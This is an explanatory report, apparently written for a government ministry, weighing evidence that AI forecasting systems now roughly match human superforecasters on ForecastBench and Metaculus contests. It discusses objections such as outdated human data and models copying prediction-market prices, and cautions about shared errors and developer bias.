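In July 2026 the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* prompted the Forecasting Research Institute to publish its latest comparison, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The comparison reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters out what is irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their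 reasoning to produce the final answer.

ForecastBench converts Brier scores into an index on which a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always says 50% gets 50. In October, Harford reported scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. A forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and a 31.1% chance to every event that didn't. Superforecasters are therefore much better than chance but far from perfect.

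Before the July announcement, Good Judgment had objected to suggestions that AI was about to win. It said that the superforecasters had answered their questions in 2024 and AI systems were answering different ones, so the comparison depended on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. It also said that many questions were about weather, sport or finance, where quick access to data helps, and that with new systems entering every two weeks, one might eventually pass the human score by luck. After the announcement, it added that the superforecasters had worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams do better than individuals. The institute acknowledges that its human data is old and that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

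Good Judgment also suspected that the AI systems were copying market prices. About half of the questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, and the systems had access to the current market price, which works like a crowd's probability estimate. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment could lose customers to AI, which gives it a motive to object, but others can check this objection without trusting the company.

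*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price. It found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was clearly more accurate after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price, and the superforecasters had seen the prices too. On market questions, the benchmark's basic models scored 68.1 when given the price, while copying it would have scored 70.93. Without the price they scored 51.5, barely better than always forecasting 50%.

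This should worry the ministry, because there is no actively traded market on whether AI will read scans unsupervised in 2038. The best systems can search for evidence, so they would probably do better without a market price than those basic models did, though it is unclear how much better.

The most convincing reply to the complaint about old human data is a contest in which people and AI systems answered the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The four best individual forecasters were still human.

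In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) writes that AI is now nearly as good as the best human forecasters, a year after he argued that it couldn't compete with them. He discloses that he works with an AI forecasting company, so he has a stake in the new opinion, but he also had to admit in public that his old one was out of date.

An AI system has no career to protect and can move a forecast from 2045 to 2032 overnight without embarrassment. But it learns about AI from the same published record as everyone else, including inflated abstracts, papers about old models and confident predictions of failure. Searching the web gives it newer information, but not results that companies keep private. Its developer may also have a stake in what it predicts. A company that trains a model on its own optimistic account of AI could unintentionally make the model's forecasts optimistic. Harford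 raises a broader concern about powerful companies controlling widely trusted forecasts, because a forecast can influence the events it describes.

The ministry could compare systems from several developers, but it shouldn't assume that more systems are better. In the Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by about 12 points, far more than the team of the best ten did. Systems trained on much the same text may also share many errors.

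AI could be most useful for research the official has no time to do, such as finding out how long regulators took to approve earlier medical software and how quickly hospitals then bought it. Harford warns that people who just ask a machine for the answer miss what they would have learned by working through the question. The ministry should therefore ask its experts for their own forecasts before showing them the AI's. If they all see the same AI forecast first, its mistakes may carry over into all of their forecasts.
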